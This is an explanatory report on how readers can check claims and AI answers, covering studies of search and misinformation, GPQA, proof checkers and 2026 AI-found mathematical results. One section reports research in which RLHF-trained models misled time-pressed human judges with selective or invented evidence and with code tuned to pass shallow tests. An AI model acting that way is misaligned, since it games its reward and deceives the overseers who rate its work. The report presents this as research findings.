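| 4 | Before and after searching | Up to 72 hours | +6.7 | +3.0 (could be chance) |
| 5 | Separate groups | Up to 72 hours | +10.7 | +15.0 |

Searching made people more likely to believe false stories in every experiment. The increases of 18–22% that Yazan and colleagues quote from this research are relative. In the first experiment, for example, the share of people who believed a false story rose from about 30% to about 36%. In the second, 17.6% of those who had correctly called a story false or misleading changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had believed it changed the other way.

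But searching also made people believe more of the true stories. Discernment, measured as belief in true stories minus belief in false ones, rose by 1.5 and 4.3 points in the experiments with separate groups and fell by 1.9 to 5.0 points in the others. Some of these differences may be due to chance, and in the before-and-after experiments some people may have changed their answers because the researchers asked twice. The clearest pattern is that searching made people more likely to believe both true and false stories.

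In the fifth experiment, searching raised belief in true stories from low-quality outlets by 23 points, compared with 9 points for those from mainstream outlets. A reader who judged only the publisher would have rejected many of the low-quality outlets' true stories, and searching for the story itself could correct that.

### What people typed and what they found

In their fifth experiment, Aslett and colleagues used a browser extension to record people's Google results. Of those searching about a false story, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 15% of those searching about a true one. Searching raised belief in false stories among people who got unreliable results, but not among those who saw only very reliable sites. This fits the idea of a data void, but it doesn't prove that unreliable results caused the false beliefs, because the people who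 got them may already have held different beliefs.

The wording of a search made a large difference to whether it returned unreliable sites. When people pasted in a false story's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included that phrase, 63% returned at least one unreliable site, while searches that used "famine" without "engineered" returned none. Reliable outlets had written about famine but had no reason to use the phrase "engineered famine".

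Better wording would still solve only part of the problem. About 9% of searches used the exact headline or address, and at the rates above, those would account for only about a quarter of the searches that returned an unreliable site.

Pasting a sentence from an AI answer into a search engine risks the same mistake, especially if the sentence contains an unusual phrase the AI copied from a dubious page. A search that describes the event in plain words is more likely to find other accounts.

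Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, asked whether this research undermines the advice to open new tabs and look for confirmation. The research does undermine the bare instruction to "search for it", but the participants got only limited guidance and no course in judging the sites they found. Aslett and colleagues call lateral reading lessons an interesting step that deserves more testing. In the later German trial, which taught people how to search for evidence, discernment improved slightly.

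Belief in falsehoods can also fall after a search. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after an internet search, and their average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They may have started out more doubtful than the people in the news experiments, or found better information.

### When a search finds nothing

A lack of reliable confirmation is weaker evidence against a new claim than against an old one. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, a reliable outlet has a 30% chance of confirming it within a day and a 90% chance within a month. If it is false, no reliable outlet ever confirms it. When a search finds no confirmation after one day, the claim still has a 41% chance of being true (0.7 ÷ 1.7), compared with 9% after a month (0.1 ÷ 1.1).

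These figures are invented. Waiting helps most with claims important enough for somebody to investigate, because many small stories never get careful coverage. In the third experiment by Aslett and colleagues, searching months after publication still raised belief in false stories.

Asking an AI model can also make a true claim look false. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (Cook, 2026) describes asking Claude in July 2026 about a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. A mathematician had announced the counterexample a couple of days earlier, after finding it with another Claude model. Claude replied that nobody had found one and that the problem was still open. A reader who used that reply to check the news would have rejected a correct report.

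### Half an hour on a question outside your field

More searching doesn't necessarily help someone who lacks the background to understand what they find. Rein and colleagues measured this when they created GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The standard version has 448 questions, each with four options. Specialists wrote them to be "Google-proof", so that people outside the field would struggle to answer them even with a search engine.

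*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites results in which highly skilled people from outside the relevant field got only 34% of questions right, despite having free use of the web and spending more than 30 minutes per question on average. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect.

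Guessing alone would produce a score of 25%, so 34% overstates what the searches achieved. Suppose people worked out some of the answers and guessed the rest at random. If *k* is the share they worked out, then:

k + (1 − k) × 0.25 = 0.34

This gives a *k* of 12% for the non-experts. The same calculation gives 53% for the experts. At 30 minutes per question, a non-expert would spend more than four hours for each answer they worked out, and few checks are worth that much time.

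The question writers deliberately chose questions that a search would not settle, so these numbers don't apply to technical questions in general. Many specialist facts, such as a compound's melting point, are easy to look up. GPQA shows that even a diligent search can go badly when the answer depends on combining several ideas the searcher doesn't understand.

GPQA's "Diamond" subset is even less suitable for judging human readers. It contains only the 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so the selection itself creates a large gap between the two groups.

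When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39%, a little better than the non-experts with web access. The strongest models now score well above the experts' 65%. A non-expert who overruled one of these models on such a question would usually make the answer worse. But the model's high average doesn't show which of its answers are wrong.

A reader could ask a domain expert, who would still get about a third of these questions wrong. Agreement between two experts would be stronger evidence. If each is right 65% of the time and their errors are random and independent, they will choose the same answer on about 46% of the questions, and that answer will be right about 91% of the time. The true accuracy is probably lower, because a misleading question may lead both experts to the same wrong answer.

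### Three minutes with the source in hand

Checking can fail because people have too little time, just as it can when they have too little knowledge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied people who had everything they needed to check an answer except enough time. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that would get high ratings. If raters miss certain errors, the model's wrong answers can get high ratings too.

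The researchers compared two small models before and after such training. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read. They chose between two options after seeing the model's choice and its argument. In the other task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on test inputs.

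| Human judgements that were wrong | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, model trained on ratings for that task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, model trained on general chatbot ratings | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their answers more often. On the reading task, after task-specific training, people misjudged more than half of the answers. They accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers, up from 41.0% before the training. With the more general training, that share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

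The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments containing subtle errors. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. Wen and colleagues had not told the models to deceive anyone, but wrong answers that looked right earned the same reward as correct ones.

The programming result depends partly on how the researchers set the reward. In a pilot study, people tried an average of 2.4 simple test inputs per program, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. A program could earn full reward and still fail on large or unusual inputs.

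These models were much weaker than today's, so the error rates are mainly of historical interest. The time limits also made the reading task unusually hard, but a busy person who skims a long report to check an AI summary is in a similar position. And in the 2026 CSIRO experiment, a persuasive explanation again led people to accept wrong answers.

### Results that nobody has seen before

In 2026, AI models solved several famous mathematical problems. Nobody could look up whether the solutions were right, so mathematicians had to check the work itself. Some solutions were far harder to check than others.

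| Result | What needed checking | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance disproof, May | A written argument | Nine outside mathematicians verified it |
| Jacobian counterexample, July | A short calculation | By hand, with algebra software and with proof checkers |
| Riemann Hypothesis, November | 17 million lines of formal proof | Several proof checkers, against a statement that experts had already examined |
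| VP ≠ VNP, November | Two formal proofs, of about 73,000 and 440,000 lines | A proof checker, leaving people to confirm the statements |

The unit distance result is closest to traditional mathematical practice. An internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to The Decoder, nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. A reader who isn't a mathematician can't repeat their work but can find out who they are and what they confirmed, so lateral reading works again once independent experts have reported.

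The Jacobian conjecture concerns formulas that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The *Jacobian determinant* measures how much such a formula stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the formula can be reversed, so two different inputs never produce the same output.

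On July 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture found with the company's Fable model. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* takes its title from his casual post on X announcing the result. Taking bearings on the post would have produced mixed results, because its author was a mathematician but worked for the company whose model had found the counterexample.

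Fortunately, readers didn't have to decide how far to trust him. On the blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao gives the formula in full. It turns three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* into three new ones, the last of which is:

2x − 3x²y − x³z

For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), this comes to 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is 0. The inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also give 0. The other two formulas take a little more arithmetic, but all three inputs produce the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0), so the three formulas together can't be reversed.

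The other half of the check is to show that the determinant is always −2. This takes some calculus, which algebra software can do. In *Jacobian conjecture solution*, on Quantum Calculus, a mathematician gives a few lines of code that verify the counterexample.

Tao calls the verification extremely quick, but finding the formula was much harder. The determinant could have contained 1,329 unwanted terms, all of which cancel. He thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could have found such a formula by brute force.

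By July 21, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) had also confirmed the result with the proof checker Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They showed that the counterexample disproves the conjecture in every dimension from three upwards. They made no claim about two dimensions, where the problem is still open, so a headline saying that the conjecture is false would need that qualification.

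### What a proof checker guarantees

Most proofs can't be reduced to a short calculation, but a program called a *proof checker* can test whether each step follows from earlier steps, definitions and basic assumptions. Someone first has to write the proof in a formal language, which doesn't allow phrases such as "it is easy to see that" in place of reasoning.

Lean is a widely used proof checker. People or AI models can use elaborate tools to construct a Lean proof, but a small core program called the *kernel* then checks the result. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that errors in the other tools therefore can't make a false proof count as valid. Users can also export a proof and check it with a separate program on another machine.

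The kernel can contain errors too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that Lean has had a *soundness bug*, a flaw that could let it accept an invalid proof. Independent checkers reduce this risk because programs written by different people in different languages are unlikely to share the same flaw.

Mathematicians used this approach on the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with important consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean code. Later that day, Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that all 175,187 modules had compiled without errors and that a separately written kernel had accepted the whole proof in just under 28 minutes.

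Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, the basic assumptions that a proof may use without proving them. Without this check, an author could add an extra axiom unnoticed, such as "the Riemann Hypothesis is true", and then prove the hypothesis in one line.

By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the developers of Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, declared full confidence in the proof. They didn't have to read 17 million lines, because the programs had checked every step, but people still had to read the statement of the theorem.

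### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what the mathematicians meant. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. The Lean version looks the same, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

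A mistake that makes a formal statement too easy to prove is more dangerous than one that makes it false, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. Suppose a theorem is supposed to cover every number greater than 3, but someone mistypes the condition as "greater than 5 and less than 3". No number meets that condition, so the theorem is true whatever its conclusion. Lean would accept a proof of it, but the proof would establish nothing about numbers greater than 3.

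Checking the statement can take a single glance or weeks of work. The statement of the Riemann Hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully, and two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, however, needed more than 10,000 lines of additional code at the time of Xena's article.

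Some formal proofs don't cover a paper's main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture from 1960 in full generality, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

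OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. A proof checker catches this kind of mistake, but only in the parts of a paper that somebody has formalised.

The VP ≠ VNP proofs raise the same question about statements. The problem concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. The formulas for larger tables also differ only in their signs. Yet computers can calculate determinants quickly, while the best known method for permanents takes roughly twice as much work with each added row and column (Naru News, *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture*, 2026). The proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate permanents efficiently.

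Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026) reports that Anthropic released its proof first, as a 70-page paper with about 73,000 lines of Lean code. OpenAI followed less than four hours later with about 440,000 lines. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) notes that Lean had verified every step of Anthropic's proof but could not check whether the formal theorem matched the one in the paper. People would have to find any omitted condition or altered definition.

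The second proof helps here. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points. If the teams wrote their formal statements separately, the same mistake is less likely to appear in both, though two AI models may still misread a definition in the same way.

### Why mathematicians ignore the author

Someone who checks a proof line by line is reading vertically. In 2011, Shanahan and colleagues compared how experts in history, chemistry and mathematics read. The mathematicians ignored the author, but the historians treated the author as an important clue. Both habits make sense. Historians can't observe the Battle of Lexington for themselves, so they have to consider why a witness might be lying. A complete proof contains everything needed to judge it, and it is no less valid if its author is careless or stands to profit from it.

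Most AI answers are more like the historian's documents than the mathematician's, because the evidence needed to check them lies outside the text. An answer about a medicine doesn't contain the data from the trial behind it, and close reading can't supply them. Vertical reading works when the text includes all the evidence and the reader can follow it, which is why some car enthusiasts could spot errors in a Wikipedia article without leaving the page.

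Even mathematicians need outside information to decide what to read. If each of OpenAI's 722 papers took a day to check, one mathematician would need about three working years to check them all. The author's record, a colleague's recommendation or a Lean proof can help them choose where to begin.

Relying on Lean also partly means trusting others. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results verified in Lean, but describes this as basically an appeal to authority. He wants mathematicians to keep questioning a claim until they have convinced themselves. This is a good objection to treating a certificate as a substitute for understanding, but a weaker one to believing the result, since anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat the check.

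Few people, though, have a computer that can check the largest proofs. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. The company had to give him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Everyone else has to rely on reports from people like him, and can judge those reports by asking who ran the check, on what and with which programs.

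A verified proof can also be hard to learn from. OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately, along with a version in the proof assistant Lean. In a talk abstract that appears in Aaronson's *Podcast about the Topic*, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz says the written proof isn't especially readable for human mathematicians. She scheduled a two-hour session on the proof in Austin.

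### Checks that need no outside source

Original results include everyday work as well as mathematical proofs. Few people will ever check a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but many ask AI to analyse their own sales figures or write a program for their own use. If AI reports that a shop's takings rose by 12% in March, the owner can't confirm the figure by looking it up online.

The shopkeeper can recompute the figure in a spreadsheet, which is a better check than asking the same chatbot again. Checking the inputs also helps, since a correct sum over the wrong rows gives the wrong answer.

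For a program, the equivalent is to run tests. If an error affects 5% of possible inputs, two randomly chosen tests would reveal it only about 10% of the time (1 − 0.95²). The programming problems used by Wen and colleagues came with an average of 34 tests, and that many random tests would reveal the error about 83% of the time. Programs often fail on awkward inputs, such as an empty list or a very large number, so testing those can work better than choosing inputs at random.

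A checker can test a formula or general claim on special cases whose answers are already known. Suppose an AI says that if everyone in a group of *n* people shakes hands once with everyone else, there will be n − 1 handshakes. This is right for one person (no handshakes) and two people (one handshake). But three people shake hands three times, and the formula gives two. One failed case is enough to reject a general claim, however many others it passes. The correct formula is n(n − 1)/2.

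When none of these is possible, the reader needs a domain expert. Experts have little time, so a narrow question is more likely to get a careful answer than a request to look over 70 pages. An expert in algebraic complexity might take weeks to check a proof of VP ≠ VNP, but could tell much sooner whether its formal definitions of VP and VNP are the standard ones.
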